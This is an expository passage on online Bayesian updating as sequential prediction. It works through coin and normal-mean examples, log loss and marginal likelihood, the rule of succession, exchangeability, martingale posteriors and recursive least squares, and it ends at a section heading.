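# Online Bayesian updating as sequential prediction

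## How a model predicts each observation before learning from it

Online Bayesian updating is a way of learning from data that arrive one at a time. The forecaster, a person or a program, starts with a statistical model that has an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin, and a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. Each observation moves probability toward the values under which it was likely and away from the others. A robot can work out its position this way from a series of sensor readings. Laplace did equivalent calculations in the 18th century.

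In sequential prediction, a forecaster must assign a probability to each observation before it arrives, as well as learn from it afterwards. The learning is judged by how much probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. Predicting and updating are parts of the same calculation, which is why data compression and hypothesis testing often come up in this subject.

The *stream* is the sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and the forecaster predicts each one before seeing it. The *likelihood* $p(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a parameter value $\theta$ assigns to an observation $x$. The *prior* is the distribution over parameter values before an observation, and the *posterior* is the distribution after it.

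### One round

The statistician Philip Dawid describes the loop in its most general form in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. After seeing the first $i$ observations, the forecaster issues a forecast for the next one, sees the outcome and repeats. Only the forecasts and the outcomes count toward the assessment. Dawid calls this *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". He allows almost anything as a forecast, including a single number or an action. In the Bayesian version, the forecast is a probability distribution.

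Write $\pi_{t-1}(\theta)$ for the forecaster's distribution over the parameter after $t-1$ observations, and assume for now that the observations are independent once $\theta$ is fixed. Before $x_t$ arrives, the forecaster averages the likelihood over that distribution:

$$p_t(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, \pi_{t-1}(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

This is the *predictive distribution*, called the prior predictive in the first round and the posterior predictive in later ones. If the parameter has only a few possible values, the integral is a sum.

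Then $x_t$ arrives and the forecaster incurs the *log loss*, $-\log p_t(x_t)$, measured in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for base 2. The loss is zero if the forecaster gave the outcome probability 1, one bit for probability ½, about 6.6 bits for probability 0.01, and infinite for probability 0.

Only now does the forecaster apply Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_t(\theta) = \frac{p(x_t \mid \theta)\, \pi_{t-1}(\theta)}{p_t(x_t)} .$$

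The new posterior serves as the prior for round $t+1$, and the loop starts again.

The denominator in Bayes' rule makes the new distribution sum to one, and people often drop it and write "proportional to" instead. It equals the probability that the forecaster gave $x_t$ before seeing it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), which studies the network architecture behind current language models, writes this term as a sum, over all hypotheses, of prior weight times likelihood. The loss is computed from the same probability, so a forecaster who has computed the loss already has the denominator for the update.

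A small example shows all of this with numbers. A coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and the forecaster gives each possibility prior weight ½. The first forecast for heads is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5 .$$

The coin lands heads. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats, and the weight on 0.8 becomes $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8$. The second forecast for heads is therefore

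$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68 .$$

The coin lands heads again. This time the loss is only 0.386 nats, and the weight on 0.8 rises to $0.64 / 0.68 = 0.941$.

The product of the two forecasts is $0.5 \times 0.68 = 0.34$, which equals the probability of two heads calculated before any flips. A coin with bias 0.2 gives two heads with probability 0.04, a coin with bias 0.8 gives them with probability 0.64, and the average is 0.34.

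### Why the losses add up to one number

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. The probability that the Bayesian forecaster's model assigned to the whole stream before any of it arrived is the *marginal likelihood*,

$$Z_n = \int p(x_1 \mid \theta) \cdots p(x_n \mid \theta)\, \pi_0(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence into the probability of its first element, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For a Bayesian forecaster those conditional probabilities are the successive forecasts. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, derives the same thing from the update itself. The posterior after $t-1$ rounds is the product of the first $t-1$ likelihoods and the prior, divided by $Z_{t-1}$. Put that into the predictive integral and it becomes

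$$p_t(x_t) = \frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}}, \qquad Z_0 = 1 .$$

Multiplying these ratios over all rounds cancels everything except $Z_n$. Taking logarithms,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_t(x_t) = -\log Z_n .$$

Cumulative log loss is the negative log of the marginal likelihood. In the coin example, the marginal likelihood is $Z_1 = 0.5$ after one toss and $Z_2 = 0.34$ after two. The ratio $Z_2/Z_1 = 0.68$ is the model's forecast probability for the second outcome. The losses on the two tosses are $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ and $-\ln 0.68 = 0.386$ nats, which add up to $-\ln 0.34 = 1.079$ nats.

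Much of this does not depend on Bayes. Grünwald and Roos (2019) point out in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that any probability distribution over whole sequences yields a forecasting strategy, by conditioning on the observations so far. Conversely, any strategy that outputs a probability distribution each round, however it is chosen, defines a distribution over whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities forecast for its observations, and these products sum to one over all possible sequences. Every probabilistic forecaster therefore has a total loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the stream. The Bayesian forecaster is the special case in which that probability is an average over parameter values.

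A forecaster's probabilities for all possible streams must add up to one, so putting more probability on some streams leaves less for others, and no forecaster can do well on every stream.

### What depends on the order

After $n$ independent observations, the posterior is the prior times the product of the $n$ likelihoods, rescaled, so the order of the observations does not affect it. For the two-bias coin, each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. Two heads give odds of 16 to 1, which is the probability of 0.941 from before. A head and a tail, in either order, bring the odds back to even.

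Updating one observation at a time therefore gives the same posterior as updating on the whole batch. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) states this as a theorem for observations that are independent given the parameter. *Batch Learning Equals Online Learning in Bayesian Supervised Learning* (Lê, 2026) proves a stronger version for predicting labels from inputs. Its proof allows each label to have its own distribution and requires neither discrete data nor likelihoods with a common density, whereas earlier general proofs assumed one or the other. In practice, the forecaster can discard each observation after using it, because the posterior retains what matters for the parameter. *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) adds the condition that the model must be well specified, meaning that some parameter value describes the source.

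If the likelihood of each observation depends on earlier ones, as with words in a sentence, the forecaster uses $p(x_t \mid \theta, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ in both formulas. One-by-one and batch updating still agree, because the chain rule factors the same joint likelihood. But the order of the observations is now part of the data, so shuffling them generally changes the posterior.

The individual forecasts are another matter. They depend on the order even when the posterior at the end does not. Three tosses of the two-bias coin are enough to see it:

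| Order of outcomes | Probability given to each outcome | Product | Total log loss (nats) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, tails | 0.5, 0.68, 0.235 | 0.08 | 2.526 | 0.937 |
| heads, tails, heads | 0.5, 0.32, 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.526 | 0.962 |
| tails, heads, heads | 0.5, 0.32, 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.526 | 0.962 |

In the first row, the forecaster assigns increasing probability to heads and then takes one large loss, 1.447 nats, on the tail. In the other two rows, the tail comes earlier and its loss is smaller, but the loss on the last head is larger. The total log loss is the same in all three rows, as the chain rule requires.

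Squared error, the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to what happened, lacks this property, and the last column shows the discrepancy. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that only the log score has it among scores that average a decreasing function of the loss over the posterior and then take a logarithm. For ordinary Bayesian updating, the likelihood is the only such function that gives the same total however one orders or groups the data.

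A score that counts every round gives the first forecasts, which rest almost entirely on the prior, as much weight as the later ones. Fong and Holmes generated 100 observations from a straight line with noise and scored three models: a constant, a line and a parabola. With a prior variance of 0.1 or 1 on the slope and curvature coefficients, the line had the highest log marginal likelihood. With a variance of 10,000, which many people would consider harmlessly vague, the constant scored highest on the same data, at −158.82 against −160.81 for the line. The vague prior had spread the line's early forecasts so widely that its later forecasts did not make up the lost score. When Fong and Holmes used a tenth of the data as a warm-up and scored only the rest, averaging over random splits, the line scored highest under all three priors. However, this score no longer covers the whole stream, and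 its total depends on which observations serve as the warm-up.

### Why the score comes first

Suppose the forecaster updates on each toss before recording the probability of its result. For two heads, the recorded probabilities are 0.68 and 0.765, and their product is 0.52. It would be 0.34 if the forecaster recorded each probability before updating. The score is higher only because the forecaster has already seen each result. The product is also 0.52 for two tails, and it is 0.34 for each mixed pair. These four products add up to 1.72, but the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1, so the score no longer measures prediction.

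A more flexible model's score improves even more if the model learns from each observation before predicting it. For example, a forecaster who estimates a coin's bias as the observed share of heads would, after one head, estimate it as 1 and get a perfect score for a toss they had already seen.

Dawid's "no peeping" rule forbids using an observation in its own forecast, an error that his tutorial *Prequential Analysis* calls "substitution bias". The tutorial also contrasts sequential prediction with cross-validation, which holds out part of the data for testing and then rotates the parts. Cross-validation keeps each observation out of its own forecast, but observation A helps to forecast B and B helps to forecast A. This never happens in a sequential scheme, because each forecast uses only earlier observations.

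In 2026, OpenAI held a public contest to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes after ten minutes of training. Entries were scored by log loss, in bits per byte of unseen text. Some entries violated the rule that a model must predict each observation before learning from it. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights an entry that followed the rule while learning during the test. It scored each chunk of a document, adapted the model only on chunks it had already scored, and reset the model at the end of the document. The organizers accepted this entry, which used gradient steps rather than Bayes' rule to adapt the model.

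Other entries used test text before predicting it, mostly by accident. The blog post *Parameter Golf* describes one that ran a table of recent word fragments alongside the model, to boost fragments that the recent text made likely. Its check for whether to apply the boost used the fragment it was about to score. On the last day, several entries reached about 1.043 to 1.047 bits per byte because a faulty script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data.

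A third group of entries appeared to do better still, scoring 0.8 to 1.0, while the best valid entry scored 1.0565. Their error was in how they converted probabilities for multi-byte fragments into probabilities for single bytes, not in looking ahead at the data. They took roots, so a two-byte fragment with probability 0.25 put 0.5 on each of its bytes. Four such fragments with different first bytes would give the possible first bytes a total probability of 2. This is another form of the 1.72 problem, and it explains why log loss is meaningful only when the forecast probabilities add up to one.

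### Regret

A total loss on its own is hard to read. Nobody can predict a fair coin for less than one bit per toss, so a large loss may reflect a poor forecaster or just an unpredictable stream. *Regret* separates the two by comparing the forecaster with the best single parameter value, chosen in hindsight:

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_t(x_t) \; - \; \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(x_t \mid \theta) .$$

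After two heads from the two-bias coin, the best value in hindsight is 0.8, with a loss of 0.446 nats. The forecaster lost 1.079 nats, so its regret is 0.633 nats, the extra loss from not knowing the coin's bias in advance. After one head and one tail, both values give the same loss and the regret is zero. Regret cannot be negative for a Bayesian forecaster with a fixed parameter, because the marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihoods under each value, and an average never exceeds its largest term.

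Regret depends on which values the forecaster is compared with. If every bias between 0 and 1 were included, the best value after two heads would be 1, its loss would be zero, and the same two forecasts would have a regret of 1.079. Ohn instead compares the forecaster with a fixed target value tied to the source of the data, which can do no better on a given stream than the best value in hindsight. Grünwald and Roos use the best value in hindsight, and note that in regular models a good forecaster's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

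### An estimate is not a forecast

A *plug-in predictor* picks one estimated parameter value each round and forecasts as if it were true, while a Bayesian forecaster averages over all possible values, weighted by the posterior. Dawid treats plug-in prediction as a separate kind of system. After one head from the two-bias coin, the best estimate of the bias is 0.8, which is also the plug-in forecast for heads, and the Bayesian forecast is 0.68. The plug-in predictor has the smaller loss if heads comes up next (0.223 nats against 0.386) and the larger loss if tails does (1.609 against 1.139).

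If a coin's probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, the plug-in predictor estimates it as 1 after a single head, and a tail on the next toss then gives an infinite loss. Grünwald and Roos recommend smoothing the estimate, for instance to (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1). For coins and many-sided dice, a smoothed estimate like this can exactly equal a Bayesian forecast, as Laplace's rule of succession also does, but in most models the two are only similar.

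The Bayesian forecast and a coin with a known bias of 0.68 can give the same probability for the next toss but differ further ahead. After one head, the Bayesian probability that the next two tosses are both heads is $0.8 \times 0.64 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.52$, compared with 0.462 for the coin of known bias. The Bayesian probability is higher because a head on the first of those tosses makes a head on the second more likely, whereas tosses of a coin with a known bias are independent. Grünwald and Roos call such a forecast "improper", meaning that it may match no member of the model.

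A forecaster can predict well with poor parameter estimates. In Dawid's example, a stream of normally distributed values has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$. Each value is the sum of $\mu$, a random shift shared by the whole stream, and its own noise. The average of the data converges to $\mu$ plus the shift, and more data cannot separate the two, so its error as an estimate of $\mu$ still has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ in the limit. The usual estimate of the correlation is zero, which is also wrong. But the next value also contains the shift, so a forecaster who centers the prediction on the average and takes the spread from the data gets ever closer to the correct predictive distribution.

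## Exact updates from Laplace to Kalman, 1763–1960

The coin in the previous section had only two possible biases. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, worked on the case where an event's probability can be anything from 0 to 1. After his death, his friend Richard Price found the work among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society, which published it in 1763 as *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. In it, Bayes imagined a square table so level that a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere on it. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through its resting place, parallel to the table's left edge. They then throw another ball $n$ times and count how many times it stops to the left of the line.

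Let $\theta$ be the share of the table to the left of the line. Someone who hears only the counts, $s$ throws on the left and $f$ on the right, has to work out where the line probably is. For a given $\theta$, those counts have probability

$$\binom{n}{s}\,\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}.$$

Bayes drew this as a curve above the edge of the table. The area under the curve between two points is the joint probability that the line lies between them and the counts come out as they did. Dividing by the area under the whole curve gives the posterior probability that the line lies between those points. After three throws on the left and one on the right, for example, the probability that $\theta$ exceeds ½ is 13/16.

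On the table, the uniform prior comes from the way the ball is thrown. Most unknown events involve no such throw, and Bayes dealt with these in a note he called a scholium. He argued that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect any one number of successes in $n$ trials more than any other. The table has this property, since the area under the whole curve is $1/(n+1)$ for every $s$, so he applied the same rule to both. Price reported that Bayes had at first assumed the uniform prior, then worried that not everyone would find it reasonable.

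Bayes's scholium gives a reason for the uniform prior instead of just assuming it. Ronald Fisher objected in 1922 that a prior uniform in $\theta$ is not uniform in $\theta^2$, so ignorance seems to give different answers depending on how one writes the parameter. Counts of successes do not depend on that choice, and the uniform prior on $\theta$ is the only one that makes all counts equally likely for every $n$. But equally likely counts are also a substantial assumption. For example, few people think that 100 tosses of a coin from their pocket are as likely to give no heads as 50.

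Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, uses an entry in Bayes's notebook to date some of his results to between 1746 and 1749. In 1748, David Hume published his challenge to explain how we learn from experience, and Zabell suggests that Bayes was answering it. Bayes's essay had little immediate influence. Pierre-Simon Laplace published his own solution in a 1774 memoir, apparently without knowing of the essay. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read account of the method.

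Laplace also stated the forecasting step as a general principle. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation; first published in French in 1814), he averages over possible causes, just as the predictive distribution averages over parameter values. His example is an urn with two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Two white draws have probability 1 if both balls are white and ¼ if only one is. If the two cases start out equally likely, their posterior probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5, and the forecast probability of a third white draw is $4/5 \times 1 + 1/5 \times 1/2 = 9/10$.

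Laplace's *Mémoire sur les probabilités* of 1781 even contains the two-bias coin, as a game between players of unknown skill. The stronger player wins each game with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, and nobody knows who that is. The probability that a given player wins the first $n$ games is then

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^n + (1-\alpha)^n}{2^{\,n+1}},$$

which is more than $1/2^n$ whenever $n$ is at least 2 and the skills differ. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $n = 2$ it is 0.34, the same as the probability of two heads in the previous section. Laplace warned that people who treated each game as an independent even chance could make considerable errors.

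### The rule of succession

The calculation is easiest with the *beta distribution*. Beta$(a, b)$ has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A success multiplies the density by $\theta$, which adds 1 to $a$, and a failure multiplies it by $1-\theta$, which adds 1 to $b$. Starting from the uniform prior, the posterior after $s$ successes and $f$ failures in $n$ trials is Beta$(1+s, 1+f)$.

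The forecast for another success is the average of $\theta$ over this posterior. Since $\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}\,d\theta = s!\,f!/(n+1)!$, it equals

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{s+1}(1-\theta)^{f}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}\,d\theta} = \frac{(s+1)!\,f!/(n+2)!}{s!\,f!/(n+1)!} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Under a uniform prior, Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the probability of success on the next trial as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. If the prior is Beta$(a,b)$ instead, the forecast is $(s+a)/(n+a+b)$, as if the forecaster had already seen $a$ successes and $b$ failures. Setting both $a$ and $b$ to ½ gives the smoothed estimate that Grünwald and Roos recommend.

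Zabell works through the sequence success, failure, success, success. The forecast probabilities of these outcomes are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and their product is 1/20. The failure could have come in any of four places, and each of the four sequences has probability 1/20. The probability of three successes in four trials is therefore 1/5, which is the value $1/(n+1)$ given in Bayes's scholium, with $n = 4$.

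### The sunrise

Laplace's best-known example of the rule is also the most ridiculed. He put the start of history five thousand years back, or 1,826,213 days. The sun had risen on all of them, so by the rule one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise the next day.

Hume had already used the example in 1739, when he wrote that it would sound ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise only probable. In an appendix to Bayes's essay, Price replied by imagining a person new to the world who watches the sun go down and has no idea whether it will return. After one return Price gave odds of 3 to 1, and after a million returns about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to 1. As Zabell points out, these are the odds that $\theta$ is greater than ½. The odds on the next sunrise are much shorter, only 2 to 1 after one return by the rule of succession. According to Zabell's *Buffon, Price, and Laplace* (2005), Buffon,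 Condorcet and several others also discussed the question before 1814.

Laplace thought that 1,826,214 to 1 understated the odds of the sun rising tomorrow. In the sentence after that figure, he wrote that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees nothing that could stop it. His rule uses only the count of past sunrises, and anyone who knows some astronomy has far better evidence. Price had likewise said that his figures assumed total ignorance of nature.

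More fundamental objections concern the probability of ½ that the rule gives every event before any trials. John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should therefore think every statement in Arabic as likely true as false. Assigning ½ to every event can also lead to a contradiction. If the next ball is red with probability ½ because it is either red or not, the same argument gives ½ for blue and ½ for green, and the three probabilities add up to 1½.

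The philosopher W. E. Johnson avoided this contradiction in 1924 by treating all $t$ possible outcomes together. The forecast for an outcome seen $m$ times in $n$ trials is then $(m+1)/(n+t)$. In work published in 1932, he assumed only that this forecast depends on $m$ and $n$, not on how the other observations divide among the other outcomes. That gives $(m+k)/(n+kt)$, where $k$ can be any positive number. There was no longer a single correct forecast, because the forecaster had to choose $k$, which sets how fast the forecast responds to new observations.

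The rule also does badly with general laws. If the sun has risen $n$ times, the probability that it will rise on every day up to day $N$ is $(n+1)/(N+1)$. Zabell calculates that, after Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises, another four thousand years of daily sunrises is only 56% probable. For any record length $n$, the probability goes to zero as $N$ grows.

A uniform prior gives zero probability to $\theta$ being exactly 1, and no amount of data can change that. In 1919 Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed priors that put some weight on the endpoints. Suppose half the prior weight is on $\theta = 1$, meaning the sun always rises, and the other half is spread uniformly. The probability of $n$ sunrises in a row is 1 if $\theta = 1$ and $1/(n+1)$ under the uniform half, so after $n$ sunrises the odds in favor of $\theta = 1$ are $n+1$ to 1. For Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, the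 odds would be 1,826,214 to 1.

### Exchangeability

Laplace treated sunrises like draws from an urn with a fixed but unknown composition, and his critics wanted to know what justified this. The philosopher C. D. Broad found a clue in 1918 when he redid the calculation for draws without replacement from an urn with a finite number of balls. Assuming that every possible number of black balls was equally likely, he showed that if the first $m$ balls drawn are black, the next is black with probability $(m+1)/(m+2)$, whatever the size of the urn. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had found the same result in 1799.

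The two set-ups must give the same forecasts, even though one has a parameter that can take any value from 0 to 1 and the other has only balls. In both, all orders of the same outcomes are equally likely, and so are all possible counts. These two facts determine the probability of every sequence, and therefore every forecast.

A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering its observations does not change its probability. This is weaker than independence, under which past observations would not affect the forecasts. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not a physical mechanism. An urn's composition may be fixed, but a forecaster who does not know it learns about later draws from earlier ones and regards the order of the draws as irrelevant.

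In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proved that for any infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures there is exactly one distribution $\pi$ on $[0,1]$ such that

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\pi(\theta) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The right-hand side is the marginal likelihood of a coin with unknown bias and prior $\pi$. So if a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other and don't depend on the order of the observations, they are the same as those of someone who believes in a parameter and has a prior for it. The parameter is the long-run share of successes, which the theorem shows exists with probability 1. For other kinds of observations, the unknown is a whole distribution instead of one number. In Dawid's normally distributed stream from the previous section, for example, the shared random shift serves as the parameter.

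The sequence has to be infinite, or at least able in principle to continue forever. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one white and one black ball are exchangeable, because both orders have probability ½. But the two balls can't be the same color, and no mixture of coins rules out both two heads and two tails. For finite sequences, the mixture is over urns instead of coins.

De Finetti also used the theorem to answer Hume. With almost any prior, a long enough record concentrates the posterior around the observed frequency, so anyone who judges past and future observations exchangeable must expect future frequencies to be close to past ones. This does not show that the judgment of exchangeability is correct. For example, a forecaster who considers sunrises exchangeable has already assumed that tomorrow's should be treated no differently from earlier ones.

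### Forecasts without a prior

If forecasts imply a prior, a forecaster can start with the forecasts and never write down a prior. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2025) review this approach in *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning*. The forecaster chooses a distribution for the first observation, then one for the second given each possible value of the first, and so on. As in the previous section, any such forecasts, however strange, determine consistent probabilities for all finite sequences, and a theorem of Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea extends these to infinite sequences.

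Exchangeable forecasts need two further properties, which Fortini and Petrone state as necessary and sufficient:

- the next forecast does not depend on the order of the past observations;
- after any past, the next two observations have the same joint probability in either order.

Under the rule of succession, after $s$ heads and $f$ tails in $n = s+f$ tosses, head-then-tail and tail-then-head both have probability $(s+1)(f+1)/((n+2)(n+3))$. Suppose a forecaster who wants to learn faster instead forecasts heads with probability $(s+1)^2/((s+1)^2+(f+1)^2)$. This forecast does not depend on the order of past tosses, but after one head, the probability of head-then-tail is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and that of tail-then-head is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Any prior on the coin's bias would make these two probabilities equal, so no prior gives these forecasts.

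Berti and colleagues note that the conditions are hard to check in real problems, and that choosing forecasts directly can be as difficult as choosing a prior. They therefore also consider a weaker requirement, that the sequence be *conditionally identically distributed*, which means that, given the observations so far, all future ones have the same distribution. Today's forecast then has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, so the forecasts form a *martingale*.

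Exponential smoothing satisfies the weaker requirement but is not exchangeable, because it gives recent observations more weight. For a coin, the new forecast is $q$ times the old one, plus $1-q$ if the coin landed heads. With $q = 0.8$ and a first forecast of ½, a head followed by a tail leads to a forecast of 0.48, and a tail followed by a head leads to 0.52.

Such forecasts can also yield a posterior. The forecaster simulates the next observation from the current forecast, updates on it as if it were real, and continues for a very long time. The share of heads in the full sequence is one possible value of the parameter. Repeating the whole simulation many times gives a distribution of these values, called the *martingale posterior*. With the rule of succession after three heads and one tail, this distribution is Beta(4, 2), which is also the posterior from Bayes's rule.

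Exponential smoothing gives a much odder result because it moves its forecast a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome. If future flips are simulated from these forecasts, the forecasts can settle only at 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.6 after one head therefore implies a 60% belief that, from some point on, the coin will land heads every time. The rule has no explicit prior, but it still makes assumptions that a prior would have made visible, and this one would probably surprise someone who chose the rule because it adapts quickly.

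*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) contains a related warning that the martingale condition alone is not enough for forecasts several steps ahead. The condition fixes the average of the parameter's distribution but not its spread, and the probability of several heads in a row depends on both. A complete rule for every possible future does determine these forecasts.

How much to require of a forecasting rule is still unsettled. *TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from data tables, as its forecasting rule. The method's basic requirement is that the forecasts converge. The martingale property is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) calls the choice of conditions one of the field's key research questions.

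### Why a few numbers can be enough

A forecaster who uses the rule of succession needs only the numbers of heads and tails, not the individual tosses. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the likelihood of the whole stream depends on the data only through them. They are sufficient for any prior on the coin's bias, including the one with half its weight on $\theta = 1$.

A fixed amount of memory does not make the integrals easy, and this is where a *conjugate family* helps. It is a family of priors whose posteriors stay in the family, so an update changes only a few numbers. The beta distributions are conjugate to coin tosses. Many common models have likelihoods of the form

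$$p(x \mid \theta) = h(x)\exp\{\eta(\theta)\cdot T(x) - A(\theta)\},$$

where $T(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers computed from the observation. Multiplying such likelihoods adds up the $T(x)$ terms. A prior proportional to $\exp\{\eta(\theta)\cdot\tau - \nu A(\theta)\}$ therefore keeps its form, and the update is simply

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + T(x), \qquad \nu \leftarrow \nu + 1 .$$

For a coin, $T(x)$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so $\tau$ is its prior value plus the number of heads, and $\nu$ is its prior value plus the number of tosses.

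Small changes to a model can rule out exact updating from a short summary of the data. Suppose each observation is equally likely to come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ or from one with mean 0, and nobody records which. Each likelihood is then a sum of two terms, and multiplying $n$ of them gives $2^n$ terms, one for every way of assigning the observations to the two sources. With 30 observations there are more than a billion terms, and no short summary can replace the data.

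### Learning an unknown mean

With normal distributions, an exact update needs only a mean and a variance. Suppose the forecaster's belief about $\theta$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, which we write as $N(m, v)$. The next observation is $y = \theta$ plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance $r$. Uncertainty about $\theta$ and noise both contribute to the forecast, so the predictive distribution is

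$$y \sim N(m,\; v + r).$$

When $y$ arrives, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

$$\exp\left\{-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2v} - \frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2r}\right\}.$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is normal again. Matching the coefficients of $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ gives its variance $v'$ and mean $m'$:

$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{r}, \qquad \frac{m'}{v'} = \frac{m}{v} + \frac{y}{r}.$$

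One over a variance is a *precision*, so precisions add and the new mean is an average weighted by precision. The same result has a form better suited to a stream. Let $e = y - m$ be the forecast error, and define the *gain* as $k = v/(v+r)$. Then

$$m' = m + k\,e, \qquad v' = (1-k)\,v .$$

The gain is the share of the predictive variance that comes from not knowing $\theta$. If the forecaster knows $\theta$ well, most of the error is probably noise, so the mean hardly moves.

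Take a prior of $N(0, 4)$, noise variance 1, and observations 2 and 1:

| Observation | Predictive distribution | Forecast error | Gain | Posterior | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $N(0, 5)$ | 2 | 0.8 | $N(1.6, 0.8)$ | 2.1237 |
| 1 | $N(1.6, 1.8)$ | −0.6 | 0.444 | $N(1.333, 0.444)$ | 1.3128 |

The batch calculation uses both observations at once. The total precision is $1/4 + 1 + 1 = 2.25$, so the variance is $1/2.25 = 0.444$. The mean is $(0/4 + 2 + 1)/2.25 = 1.333$. The mean and variance match the last row. The losses sum to 3.4365 nats, which is also the negative log of the joint density of the two observations.

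### Recursive least squares

In regression, each observation $y_t$ comes with a list of known inputs $x_t$, and the forecaster wants to learn how much each input contributes. The model is $y_t = x_t^\top\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $\theta$ is now a list of coefficients. The belief about $\theta$ has a mean $m_t$ and a covariance matrix, which we write as $\sigma^2 V_t$. The steps are the same as before:

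$$a_t = \frac{1}{1 + x_t^\top V_{t-1} x_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + a_t V_{t-1}x_t\,(y_t - x_t^\top m_{t-1}),$$

$$V_t = V_{t-1} - a_t V_{t-1}x_t x_t^\top V_{t-1}.$$

The term in parentheses is the forecast error, and $a_t V_{t-1}x_t$ is the gain. Since the gain is a list, a single error can correct all the coefficients, each by a different amount. With one input that always equals 1, the formulas reduce to the example in the table.

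This is *recursive least squares*. An ordinary regression would have to invert a matrix each time data arrived. The recursion only divides by a single number, and with $p$ inputs it stores $p$ coefficients and a $p \times p$ matrix, however long the stream. Its estimate after $n$ observations equals the batch solution

$$m_n = V_n\Big(V_0^{-1}m_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad V_n = \Big(V_0^{-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

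in which the order of the data makes no difference. If $m_0 = 0$ and $V_0$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients toward zero to keep them from fitting noise.

In *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026) turn this recursion into a forecasting rule without an explicit prior. They center each forecast on $x_t^\top m_{t-1}$ and choose the shape of the distribution around it separately. They prove that if the forecaster simulates future data from these forecasts, the coefficients form a martingale and converge to a random limit. The mean of that limit is the current least-squares estimate.

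The posterior covariance still depends on the variance of the forecasts. If the predictive variance is $\sigma^2(1 + x_t^\top V_{t-1}x_t)$, which includes uncertainty about the coefficients, Agnoletto and colleagues get the posterior covariance $\sigma^2 V_n$ of the usual Bayesian model. If it is always $\sigma^2$, as for a plug-in predictor, the posterior covariance is smaller or equal, so it can understate uncertainty about the coefficients. In the example with observations 2 and 1, their formula with constant predictive variance gives a posterior variance of about 0.36 instead of 0.444 and an implied prior variance of about 1.2 instead of 4.

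Because the shape is chosen separately, the forecasts can be heavy-tailed, allowing for occasional extreme values, without changing the recursion. In simulations and on US health-survey data about blood fats, the method was about as accurate as a full Bayesian model with the same response distribution and needed only a fraction of the computation. The drawback is that recursive least squares moves the estimate in proportion to the error, however large, whereas a full Bayesian model with heavy-tailed noise gives an extreme observation less influence because it may well be an outlier.

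### When the parameter drifts

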